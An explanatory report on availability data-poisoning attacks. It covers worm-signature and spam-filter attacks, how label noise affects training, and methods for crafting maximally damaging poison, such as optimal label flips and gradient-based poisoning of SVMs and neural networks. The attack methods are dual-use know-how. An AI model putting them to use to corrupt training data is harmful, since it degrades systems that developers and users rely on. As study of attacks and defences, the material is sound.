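# Availability attacks through noisy or incorrect training data

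## What an availability attack on training data is

An availability attack on training data is an attempt to make a machine-learning model worse overall by corrupting the examples it learns from. The attacker adds noise, wrong labels or false content, and the trained model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, including ones the attacker never considered. Researchers also call this indiscriminate or non-targeted poisoning. Careless annotators and faulty sensors can corrupt training data by accident, and most of the defences in use began as remedies for such accidental errors. An attack published in 2006 already gave reason to doubt that these defences work against errors chosen on purpose.

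### How a model takes over the errors in its data

A spam filter, for example, is a model trained on past e-mails. Each e-mail in the training set has a label, "spam" or "legitimate", which is the answer the filter should give. A training program compares the model's answers with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers move away from the labels. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize the average loss over the training set.

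This procedure does not check whether a label is true. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. Suppose a legitimate message is labelled "spam" and the model, correctly, gives "spam" a probability of only 0.1. The loss on that message is 2.3, whereas with the correct label it would be 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, so it pushes the model towards the wrong answer here in the same way that it pushes the model towards the right answer when the label is correct.

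Developers judge the trained model on a test set, a group of messages held back from training. A clean test set contains none of the attacker's examples. Developers often split one pool of data into training and test sets, so a contaminated pool yields a contaminated test set. The usual measure of damage is the accuracy drop, which is the accuracy of a model trained on clean data minus the accuracy of the poisoned model, both measured on the same clean test set.

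### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning happens at the training stage. An availability attack interferes with other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, and availability poisoning does this by degrading the model on all inputs. The taxonomy classifies targeted poisoning and backdoors as integrity violations, in which the model still works on most inputs but gives the attacker's preferred answer on a few.

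The spam filter can suffer all three. In an availability attack, so much legitimate mail lands in the spam folder that the user has to search it every day or switch the filter off.

In a targeted attack, a company bidding for a contract might try to keep the victim from seeing a rival's offer. It sends the victim spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff, so that the filter learns to associate those names with spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

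In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants an odd phrase in training messages labeled "legitimate", then puts the same phrase into later spam to get it past the filter. Everyone else's mail arrives as before. The attacker has to reach the system twice, once during training and once during use.

Older papers define availability attacks differently. Nelson and colleagues called any blocking of legitimate mail an availability violation and any spam that got through an integrity violation, so they also counted the blocked bid as an availability violation. This report follows NIST, which classifies attacks by how broad the damage is.

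"Availability" also has an older meaning in computer security, where it covers denial-of-service attacks that exhaust a machine's capacity. The NIST taxonomy places energy-latency attacks under the same heading, and these require only the ability to query a trained model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites one such attack, which alters an image so that a model reading it delays the token that ends its output. Poisoned training data can have a similar effect. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites work that uses it to raise a model's energy use and response time while preserving its accuracy. These attacks waste the operator's time and electricity, and are a separate subject from attacks that make a model give wrong answers.

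Availability attacks are also defined by intent. The NIST taxonomy leaves out inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. Li and colleagues likewise treat confident false statements by language models, one cause of which is noisy data, as mainly a reliability problem. The same wrong sentence in a training set can thus be a quality defect or an attack, depending on who put it there and why. The sentence has the same effect on training either way, but the distinction matters because an attacker can choose which errors to introduce and where to put them.

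### What the attacker can do

An outsider can usually add examples to a developer's training data but cannot change the ones already there. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider adding data more realistic because altering existing data requires breaking into the database. Altering makes more sense for someone who owns the data. People who do not want a company to train on their photographs can slightly perturb them before publishing them, producing what researchers call unlearnable examples.

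Attackers also differ in which part of an example they control. Label flipping changes only the labels. As Cinà and colleagues observe, it can require changing a large share of the data, and many visibly wrong labels may raise suspicion. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls only the input, and somebody else assigns the label. For example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform used for malware detection, but antivirus tools decide its label. An attacker who controls both the input and the label has the most freedom and can compute the examples that do the most harm.

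Those computations depend on what the attacker knows. Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. At the middle level, the attacker lacks the test data, which is often proprietary. At the lowest level, the attacker has only the training data. NIST uses the broader terms white-box for full knowledge, black-box for little or none, and gray-box for everything between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them to find out how bad the worst case is. Keeping the model and data secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, build the poison against that model, and use it on the real target.

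### Counting the poison

Two numbers describe how much of the data is bad, and papers use both. The poisoning budget, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The poison fraction, λ, is the poisoned share of the whole training set:

λ = ε / (1 + ε)

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. A budget of ε = 3% adds 1,800 poisoned images, which make up λ = 2.9% of the resulting 61,800. The choice between ε and λ hardly matters at this scale, but when there are as many poisoned examples as clean ones, ε is 100% and λ is 50%. A budget above 100% means that poisoned examples outnumber clean ones.

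Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, state the conversion explicitly. They use λ as the weight of the poison in training, where the model minimises (1 − λ) times the average loss on the clean data plus λ times the average loss on the poison. In their 2022 paper, they call ε both a "poisoning budget" and a "poisoning fraction", though both terms mean the amount of poison divided by the amount of clean data. Readers comparing results need to check the denominator, because the name doesn't reliably identify it.

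### The 2006 attack on worm signatures

According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack targeted a security tool. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and a firewall can block it by looking for a signature, a pattern of bytes typical of that worm. Polymorphic worms change most of their bytes in every copy, but a few bytes must stay the same for the worm to break in. The tool, Polygraph, searched for those fixed bytes automatically by comparing a pool of suspicious network connections with a pool of innocent ones and extracting what distinguished them. Its designers knew that some innocent traffic would end up in the suspicious pool and reported that the system could tolerate 80% noise.

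*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed how a worm could supply its own noise. Each time the worm attacks a computer, it also sends a fake connection that is harmless but similar enough to end up in the suspicious pool. The fake connection serves two purposes because Polygraph had two ways of building signatures.

Two of Polygraph's three signature types consist of byte strings that a group of suspicious connections has in common. Polygraph forms the groups by repeatedly merging whichever connections yield the most specific common pattern. The attacker therefore gives each fake connection several long random strings that also appear in the worm copy it travels with, and leaves out the worm's true fixed bytes. Each worm copy then matches its own fake better than it matches any other worm copy, so Polygraph pairs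 the two and produces signatures for random strings that will never occur again.

The third type, the Bayes signature, scores each string by how much more often it appears in suspicious traffic than in innocent traffic, then adds up the scores of all the strings in a new connection. To defeat it, the attacker fills every fake with overlapping fragments of some text found in roughly 5 to 20% of normal web requests, such as the browser name "Firefox/0.10.1". Each fragment gets a modest score, but an innocent request with the whole name contains all of them, so its total exceeds the worm's. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of innocent traffic, and any higher threshold missed all the worms.

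Perdisci and colleagues counted the attack as a success when neither of the first two types matched the worm and the Bayes signature raised false alarms on more than 1% of innocent connections. With one fake per worm copy (λ = 50%), all three types failed in 44.4% of runs with one choice of text fragments and in 20% with another. With two fakes per copy (λ = 67%), the figures rose to 62.2% and 85%. Their statement that 50% noise defeats the system most of the time is therefore too strong for the three types combined, though it fits the Bayes signature alone, which failed in at least 90% of runs. They also had to write their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public. Even so, the crafted noise caused these failures at levels well below the 80% of ordinary noise that Polygraph's designers had reported as tolerable.

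### The 2008 attack on a spam filter

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes learns by counting words. If a share *s* of spam messages and a share *h* of legitimate messages contain a given word, the raw spam score of that word is

*s* / (*s* + *h*)

The filter pulls this score towards a neutral starting value when the word has appeared only a few times in the training data. It then combines the scores of a new message's most informative words, at most 150, into a number between 0 and 1. The filter labels the message legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure if it is in between.

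The attacker sends the victim e-mails that contain an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words in the basic version. These messages are unsolicited junk, so labeling them as spam is correct. When the filter is next retrained, its spam examples include every ordinary English word.

A hypothetical example shows why a small batch is enough. In an inbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a fairly rare word occurs in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its raw score is 0.09, which is good evidence of legitimate mail. Adding 101 dictionary messages means the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, which raises its score to 0.68 and makes it evidence of spam. A word ten times as common, with the same initial score, rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly through less frequent words, and most real messages contain some of them.

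The experiments added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, so the attacker controlled 1% of the resulting set. The most effective practical version replaced the dictionary with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. It made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make it useless to its user, but had only a marginal effect on how it handled real spam.

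The 1% figure somewhat understates the amount of poison, because dictionary messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, or about 86% of all the words in the poisoned data. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attack with fewer words would be harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, list the attack as white-box, but in Nelson and colleagues' account the dictionary version requires little more than a guess at the victim's language and the kind of filter. Checking for wrong labels, the natural remedy for accidental errors, would have found nothing, since every label was correct.

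### How bad data gets in

Strangers could write the spam filter's training data because the filter retrained on incoming mail. Other systems also train on data that outsiders can write. Developers of large models scrape text and images from the web, so an attacker can publish poisoned pages and wait for developers to collect them. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. User feedback is a more direct channel. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from conversations, and users taught it offensive statements.

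Companies often get labels from outside as well, by buying them from vendors or hiring people to write them. A hired labeller who guesses or lies can flip labels without touching the inputs. Attackers can also corrupt training data through telemetry, the measurements that a running system sends back. Operators of industrial plants retrain their intrusion detectors on recent sensor data because the readings drift as equipment ages. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the operators collect this data can teach the detector to accept those signals, and it will then miss the real attack.

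Outsourced training is less suited to availability attacks. Cinà and colleagues point out that a customer who pays a contractor to train a model will test it on private data before accepting it, and a model with broadly reduced accuracy would fail that test.

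## How random label errors affect what a model learns

A hired labeller who guesses adds random errors to the training labels. These errors do little harm if they are spread evenly over the classes and the developer has plenty of data. They do more harm when they are concentrated in one wrong class, or when the model has enough parameters to memorise them.

### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers describe label errors with a K × K table called the noise transition matrix, where K is the number of classes. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example whose true class is *i* is labeled *j*. The noise rate, η, is the probability that a label is wrong.

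Under symmetric noise, the error rate η is the same for every class, and errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, so each wrong label has probability η/(K − 1). Under class-dependent noise, both the error rate and the likely wrong labels depend on the true class. For example, labellers might often call a truck a car but almost never call it a frog. Experiments often use a version called pair-flip noise, which relabels a fixed share of each class as the next class on the list.

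Both models assume that the input has no effect on label errors once its class is known, so a sharp photograph of a cat is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one. Models of input-dependent noise, which papers usually call instance-dependent, do not make this assumption.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) associates symmetric noise with labellers who maliciously assign random labels, and class-dependent noise with honest confusion between similar classes. However, a malicious labeller who understood how label noise affects training would not choose symmetric noise.

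### Why evenly spread errors leave the best classifier unchanged

Suppose there are ten classes and η is 60%. Photographs of cats carry the label "cat" 40% of the time and each of the nine other labels 6.7% of the time. A model that predicts the most frequent label among similar photographs still answers "cat", even though most of the labels are wrong. The true label stays in front as long as

1 − η > η / (K − 1), which is equivalent to η < (K − 1) / K.

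The threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

The argument also covers ambiguous inputs. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that an input truly belongs to class *k*. The input can carry the label *k* because it belongs to that class and kept its label, or because it belongs to another class and an error moved it there. Adding the two probabilities gives the chance *q*ₖ of seeing the label *k*:

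*q*ₖ = (1 − η) *p*ₖ + (1 − *p*ₖ) η/(K − 1) = η/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] *p*ₖ

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the factor in square brackets is positive below the threshold. The noise therefore brings the class probabilities closer together without changing their order. The best possible classifier picks the most probable class for each input, so it is the same for clean and noisy labels. With ten classes and 60% noise, the factor is one third, and a gap of 30 percentage points between two classes shrinks to 10.

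Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned this into a theorem about neural networks. Under any symmetric noise below the threshold, and with no correction for the noise, a network's error rate converges to the lowest possible rate if its estimates of the label probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grows. The theorem gives no guarantee for a training set of fixed size. In their experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell slowly until the noise approached 90%.

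Above the threshold, the true label becomes the rarest one. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) replaced every label in MNIST with a wrong one, drawn evenly from the other nine digits. The trained network scored 0.5% on the test set, below the 10% that guessing would give. It could avoid the true digit this consistently only by using information about it. When they drew the labels at random from all ten digits, the network scored 10.1%.

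### How much extra data the errors cost

Even when the best classifier stays the same, noise makes it harder to find. With two classes, write the labels as +1 and −1, and let *m* be the average true label among a group of similar inputs. A share 1 − η of the labels keep their sign and a share η reverse it, so the average noisy label is (1 − 2η)*m*. The signal has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2η, while the random scatter of the individual labels is about as large as before. Averaging over *n* labels reduces the scatter by a factor of √*n*. To make the weaker signal stand out as clearly as the original one, a developer therefore needs about

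1 / (1 − 2η)²

times as many examples. This is 2.8 times at η = 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. The rule is rough, and works best where even the true labels of similar inputs are mixed.

With more classes, the signal shrinks by the factor in square brackets above. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports an experiment that can be used to check this. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added α randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled MNIST image, which makes the factor 1/(1 + α). The total amount of data needed should then grow as (1 + α)². To reach 90% accuracy, their network needed 2,000 correctly labelled images at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Including the noise, that is 22,000 and 510,000 images, a 23-fold increase, compared with the 21-fold increase the rule predicts.

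### Errors that favour one class

If labellers mark 60% of cat photographs as dogs, "dog" becomes the most common label for cats. Adding more photographs labelled by the same people makes the model more likely to learn this wrong label.

When all the errors in a class go to a single other class, the threshold is 50%, however many classes there are. Priebe and colleagues found that their networks tolerated this pair-flip noise up to about that limit. Rolnick and colleagues varied the unevenness of the errors more gradually, adding 20 noisy labels for every correct one and making one false class increasingly common. Accuracy stayed close to its level under noise spread evenly across the false classes until the most common false label was almost as frequent as the true one.

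This difference greatly helps an attacker. In a balanced set with ten classes, cats make up a tenth of the data. Relabelling slightly more than half of them as dogs changes about 5% of all labels, and a model that follows the majority will then classify cats as dogs. If the same number of changes were spread evenly over all classes, the true label in each class would still lead the next most common label by about 94 percentage points.

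Label errors also do damage at rates below 50% when the rates differ between classes. Suppose labellers mark 30% of legitimate e-mails as spam and 10% of spam as legitimate. An e-mail that is spam with probability *p* is then labelled spam with probability 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which exceeds one half when *p* exceeds one third. A filter trained on these labels will therefore block every message whose true chance of being spam is between a third and a half. At the lower end of this range, the chance of a mistake doubles from one third to two thirds.

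Priebe and colleagues cite a general formula for two classes with noise rates *a* and *b*, both below one half. It multiplies the lowest possible error rate by

1 + 2|*a* − *b*| / (1 − 2 max(*a*, *b*))

This gives 2 in the spam example and 1 when the two rates are equal. They state the product as the error rate the classifier approaches, but it is better read as an upper limit, since messages outside the affected range incur no loss. A developer who knew the two rates could correct for them during training.

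### Networks can fit any labels at all

So far the model has followed the majority among similar examples. A large neural network can also fit each label separately.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1.6 million parameters, reproduced 100% of the 50,000 random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing, compared with 85.75% when it was trained on the true labels. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, reproduced 95.2% of its random labels. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor.

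They also randomised part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. This is consistent with the result that symmetric noise leaves the best classifier unchanged, because a model that memorises individual labels does not average out the noise. For example, if the true classes are clearly separated, a program that copies the label of the most similar training example is wrong on new inputs with probability η, however many examples it has stored.

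Rolnick and colleagues obtained much better results under far heavier noise. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition at the time, reached 91% accuracy when trained on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. Only 11 in 101 labels were correct, while purely random labelling would have made about 10 correct. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 10 random labels per correct one reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with 5 random labels per correct one, the true class was among the network's top five predictions for 70% of test images.

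The studies differ mainly in design. Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels, so more noise meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct examples and diluted them with added ones. They also chose the best of several learning rates (training step sizes) for each noise level. The added examples were mostly repeats of the same images with different labels, which a network cannot all fit at once. The repetition does not seem to explain the result, since a smaller test with unrepeated images gave almost the same accuracy.

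The effect of wrong labels also depends on which images carry them. When Rolnick and colleagues took the mislabelled images from a different collection, CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only about half as much as when the images came from CIFAR-10 itself. Mislabelled images of pure static had no appreciable effect. The researchers stress that their noise comes from a random process and that their results do not extend to noise chosen by an adversary.

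### The regular pattern first, the wrong labels later

A network that memorises wrong labels usually learns general patterns from the correct ones first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images with correct labels peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation of random labels with little effect on learning from real ones.

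Networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones because each training step averages the parameter changes from a batch of examples. Correctly labelled cat images produce similar changes, which add up. Cat images with evenly spread wrong labels produce changes in many directions, which largely cancel out. Once the network gives the right answer for most examples, the correctly labelled ones have a small loss and produce little further change. The mislabelled ones now have a large loss, so they dominate the later steps. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made training more robust to noise, as this account predicts.

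Baygorrea and Gomes measured the two stages closely, using a small fully connected network, MNIST and symmetric noise. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated each setting ten times. These are the averages:

| Noise rate η | Highest test accuracy | Epoch of highest accuracy | Epoch at which half the wrong labels were memorised | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
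|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

Without noise, the network reached 98.6%. After five epochs at η = 60%, it gave the true digit for 94% of the mislabelled training images. By the end of training, it reproduced the wrong label for 97% of them, and its test accuracy had fallen to about 1 − η, close to what the program that copies the nearest label would achieve. Most of the damage in this experiment therefore came from continued training, and early stopping near the peak would have avoided it.

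### Whether the order holds in newer work

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can show the same two stages. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong sum, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct answer (5485 in this example) for nearly all the mislabelled additions, although it had never seen those answers. After about step 5,000, it began to reproduce the wrong sums.

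A model that had memorised mislabelled additions still solved new additions almost perfectly. When Du and colleagues decoded the model's internal state, they could read the start of the correct sum for about half of the mislabelled additions, before the last layer replaced it with the memorised one. They caution that accuracy on new problems would eventually collapse at higher noise rates, and that models do not always learn the rule before memorising.

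*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports a similar sequence in a simplified mathematical setting, where the useful signal dominates at first and the model then memorises noise.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the reverse order in two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. From the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong labels somewhat faster than the correct ones. A three-layer network trained on MNIST did the same early in training. In both cases Liu and Lu used full-batch training, which computes every step from the entire training set, and they suggest that each mislabelled example then influences each step more than each correct one does. Large networks normally train on small batches, so the result may not apply to them.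 It does show that the order depends on the training procedure, which matters for any defence that relies on that order.

The networks Liu and Lu trained on modular addition memorised the wrong labels but also learned the rule. With 80% of the labels wrong, Liu and Lu recovered nearly perfect test accuracy by keeping only the strongest periodic component of each neuron's weights, which encodes the rule.

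For image classifiers, the amount of data still seems to make a large difference. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) added up to one wrong label per correct one, so that η reached 50%. The accuracy of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, fell from 95.3% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.0% to 61.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9% when it was trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%, when it was trained on the full set of 1.28 million images.

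Peng and Jin doubled the training at this noise level so that the model would see the correct examples equally often, and they attribute the rise to this extra computation. They report that a second analysis with fixed computation confirmed the robustness. The full collection also has ten times as many classes as the subset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### Errors made by people

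All these experiments used artificial errors. Wei and colleagues studied real ones by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR training images, whose correct labels were already known. The resulting datasets are called CIFAR-N. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and about 18% of the individual labels were wrong. A majority vote reduced this to 9%. On CIFAR-100, with one worker per image, 40% of the labels were wrong.

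Workers mostly confused similar classes, such as trucks with cars or one animal with another. Mistakes between unrelated classes were rare and spread roughly evenly. For a few CIFAR-100 classes, including "streetcar", "shrew" and "pine tree", the most frequent label was wrong. These are real cases of a false majority, which more labels from the same workers would not correct. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, several photographs officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and the workers labelled them "man".

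Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors also depended on the individual image by dividing each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar-looking images. The pattern of errors differed between groups far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). They then generated artificial errors that had the same transition matrix as the human ones but ignored the image, and trained the same network on each set of errors.

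The network scored 92.9% with clean labels, between 85.0% and 86.5% with the three sets of individual human labels, and about 91% with the matching artificial labels. Human errors therefore lowered the score by 6 to 8 points, while artificial errors of the same number and direction lowered it by about 2. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the two kinds of error was only 1.2 points.

The largest gap, 9 points, appeared in a CIFAR-10 set with 40% errors. Wei and colleagues built that set by choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, which concentrates the errors on difficult images. An attacker selecting labels could produce such a set, though an ordinary group of labellers would not.

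Networks also memorised the human errors more readily than the artificial ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images. A deer that looks like a horse and is labelled "horse" fits the pattern the network is learning from real horses, so the error differs less from the regular pattern.

Researchers are still looking for artificial errors that resemble the ones people make. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) compares generated labels with CIFAR-10H, a record of how people disagree about CIFAR-10 test images. Mild corruptions generally came closer to the human pattern. A higher noise rate did not necessarily make the errors depend more strongly on the image, so the rate alone is a poor guide to how realistic a test is.

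## Label flips and data points chosen to do the most damage

An attacker who knows how a model learns can choose the examples that affect it most, instead of introducing errors at random. In a simple regression, one chosen point can cancel out a hundred correct ones. Neural networks have been harder to damage, but a 2023 attack reduced their accuracy by two to nine times as much as a 2022 attack that used the same amount of poisoned data.

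### One point against a hundred

Suppose a developer fits a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, to 100 points that all lie at *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Least squares, the standard method, picks the slope *w* that minimises the sum of the squared errors:

*w* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*² = 100 / 100 = 1

An attacker now adds one point at *x* = 10, *y* = −10. This adds −100 to the numerator and 100 to the denominator, so the slope becomes (100 − 100) / (100 + 100) = 0. A budget of ε = 1% is therefore enough to make the model predict zero for every input.

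The point is influential partly because the squared loss penalises one large error more than many small ones. It also has leverage, because changing the slope moves the prediction at *x* = 10 ten times as far as the prediction at *x* = 1. More clean data does not help if the attacker can move the point further out. Against 10,000 clean points, a single point at *x* = 100, *y* = −100 again gives a slope of zero. A misplaced decimal point could produce such an outlier by accident, but an attacker can also choose the resulting slope. For instance, with the original 100 points, placing the extra point at *x* = 10, *y* = −30 gives a slope of −1.

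Some losses limit the damage one point can do. If the developer minimises the absolute errors instead of their squares, the total with the first poisoned point is 100|1 − *w*| + 10|1 + *w*|. This is smallest at *w* = 1, so the poison has no effect. However, the attacker can still use a more extreme point, and one at *x* = 1,000, *y* = −1,000 changes the slope to −1. Lu and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a single point can push a linear regression arbitrarily far under any convex loss that grows without limit.

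The developer can close this gap by restricting the range of the inputs or by capping the loss of each point. If each absolute error is capped at 1, ignoring the poisoned point adds at most 1 to the total loss. Moving the slope by more than 0.01 would add more than that to the loss on the clean points, so the slope stays between 0.99 and 1.01. However, a capped loss is no longer convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. Trimmed regression, which drops the worst-fitting points, uses a similar idea.

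### Choosing which labels to flip

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on either side. It gives each example a score *f*, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the loss on an example is

max(0, 1 − *yf*)

An example well inside its own class has no loss and does not affect the boundary. Only the support vectors affect it, and they lie on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary.

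An example with the label +1 and a score of 3 has a hinge loss of zero. Flipping its label raises the loss to 4, and training will move the boundary to reduce that loss. An example with a score of 0.2 already has a loss of 0.8, and a flip raises it only to 1.2. Honest labellers tend to mislabel examples like the second one, because they confuse examples that look alike. An attacker can instead flip the labels of the clearest examples.

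Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this idea in 2011. Lu and colleagues (2022) explain that the attack flips the labels of examples that are not support vectors, since the wrong labels will probably turn them into support vectors. Random flipping requires only access to the data, but this attack also requires knowledge of the model and the training procedure. There are usually too many combinations of flips to test one by one, with about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert therefore treated the choice as an optimisation problem and developed an algorithm that searches for the flips that maximise an SVM's classification error.

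It is less clear which flips harm neural networks most, and simple flips do them very little harm. Lu and colleagues added mislabelled images to MNIST at ε = 3%, using a fixed rule to replace each digit's label. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost 1.52 percentage points of accuracy, but a three-layer network lost 0.05 and a small convolutional network lost 0.01. ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points on CIFAR-10.

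The two MNIST networks lost no more than 0.1 points even when the training data had as many flipped examples as clean ones. The test probably spread each digit's flips over several classes, because a single false label per digit would have been as common as the true one and would probably have caused a much larger loss.

### The attacker's two-level problem

An attacker who controls the inputs as well as the labels has far more options. Researchers describe the task as one optimisation problem inside another. Let *T* be the clean training data, *P* the poison, and *V* a clean validation set that the attacker uses in place of the unknown test set. The attacker looks for the *P* that maximises

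*L*(*V*, *w\**), where *w\** is the *w* that minimises *L*(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*)

Here *L* is the loss and *w* is the model's parameters. The developer solves the inner problem by training on the mixture. The attacker solves the outer problem, which requires predicting the result of that training.

Maximising the loss on the training mixture simplifies the attack, because the attacker and the learner then share one objective, but it works badly against neural networks. The attacker can raise this loss with points that are hard to fit but do not change the predictions on clean data. When Lu and colleagues tried it on MNIST, logistic regression's accuracy fell by 0.02 points and the convolutional network's rose by 0.42.

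Retraining the model for every possible set of points would take too long, so the attacker computes which way to move each point. In the regression example, a poisoned point at *x* = 10 gives a slope of (100 + 10*y*)/200, which falls by 0.05 whenever the attacker lowers *y* by 1. The attacker can see this from the formula without fitting the line again. The example uses *x* = 10 because the slope changes by *x*/(100 + *x*²) per unit of *y*, and this is largest at *x* = 10.

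For other models, the attacker multiplies two quantities: how much the validation loss changes when the parameters shift, and how much the parameters shift when a poisoned point moves. The first is easy to compute, but the second is hard because it depends on all of training. The main attacks differ in how they obtain this second quantity.

### Exact gradients for support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, computed the second quantity exactly. Their attack copies a training example and flips the copy's label. If the attacker moves this point very slightly, the SVM's new solution must still satisfy the conditions for an optimum. As long as the same examples remain support vectors, these conditions become linear equations whose solution gives the shift in the boundary. The attacker moves the point a small step in the direction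 that increases the validation loss, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops rising. The method also works for SVMs with curved boundaries.

In the experiments, a linear SVM learned to distinguish two handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0) from 100 training images. In the example runs, adding a single attack image (ε = 1%) raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same image with a flipped label but no other changes caused far fewer errors. The changes also made the label look less wrong. In one run, the attack straightened the lower part of a 7 labelled "1", so that it looked more like a 1.

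These figures come from a case that strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the training data and faced a model trained on only 100 images. Results also varied widely between runs. For a linear SVM, the damage can keep growing as the poisoned point moves away from the real data, so Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the point could move. Lu and colleagues later repeated the attack with the amount of poisoned data fixed at 3% and found that it grew weaker as the training set grew. The damage from poisoning a given percentage of 100 examples is therefore a poor guide to the damage from poisoning the same percentage of 60,000.

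### Running training backwards

The exact method does not scale to neural networks. It needs a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, or about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 parameters. It also assumes training has reached an exact optimum, but network training usually stops before reaching one.

The attack in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) avoids both problems. It trains the model for a limited number of steps, then retraces those steps in reverse. Each training step subtracts a small correction from the parameters, so the attacker can recover the earlier parameters by adding the correction back, instead of storing the parameters from every step. At each reversed step, the attack calculates how moving the poisoned point would have changed that step and, as a result,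 the final model.

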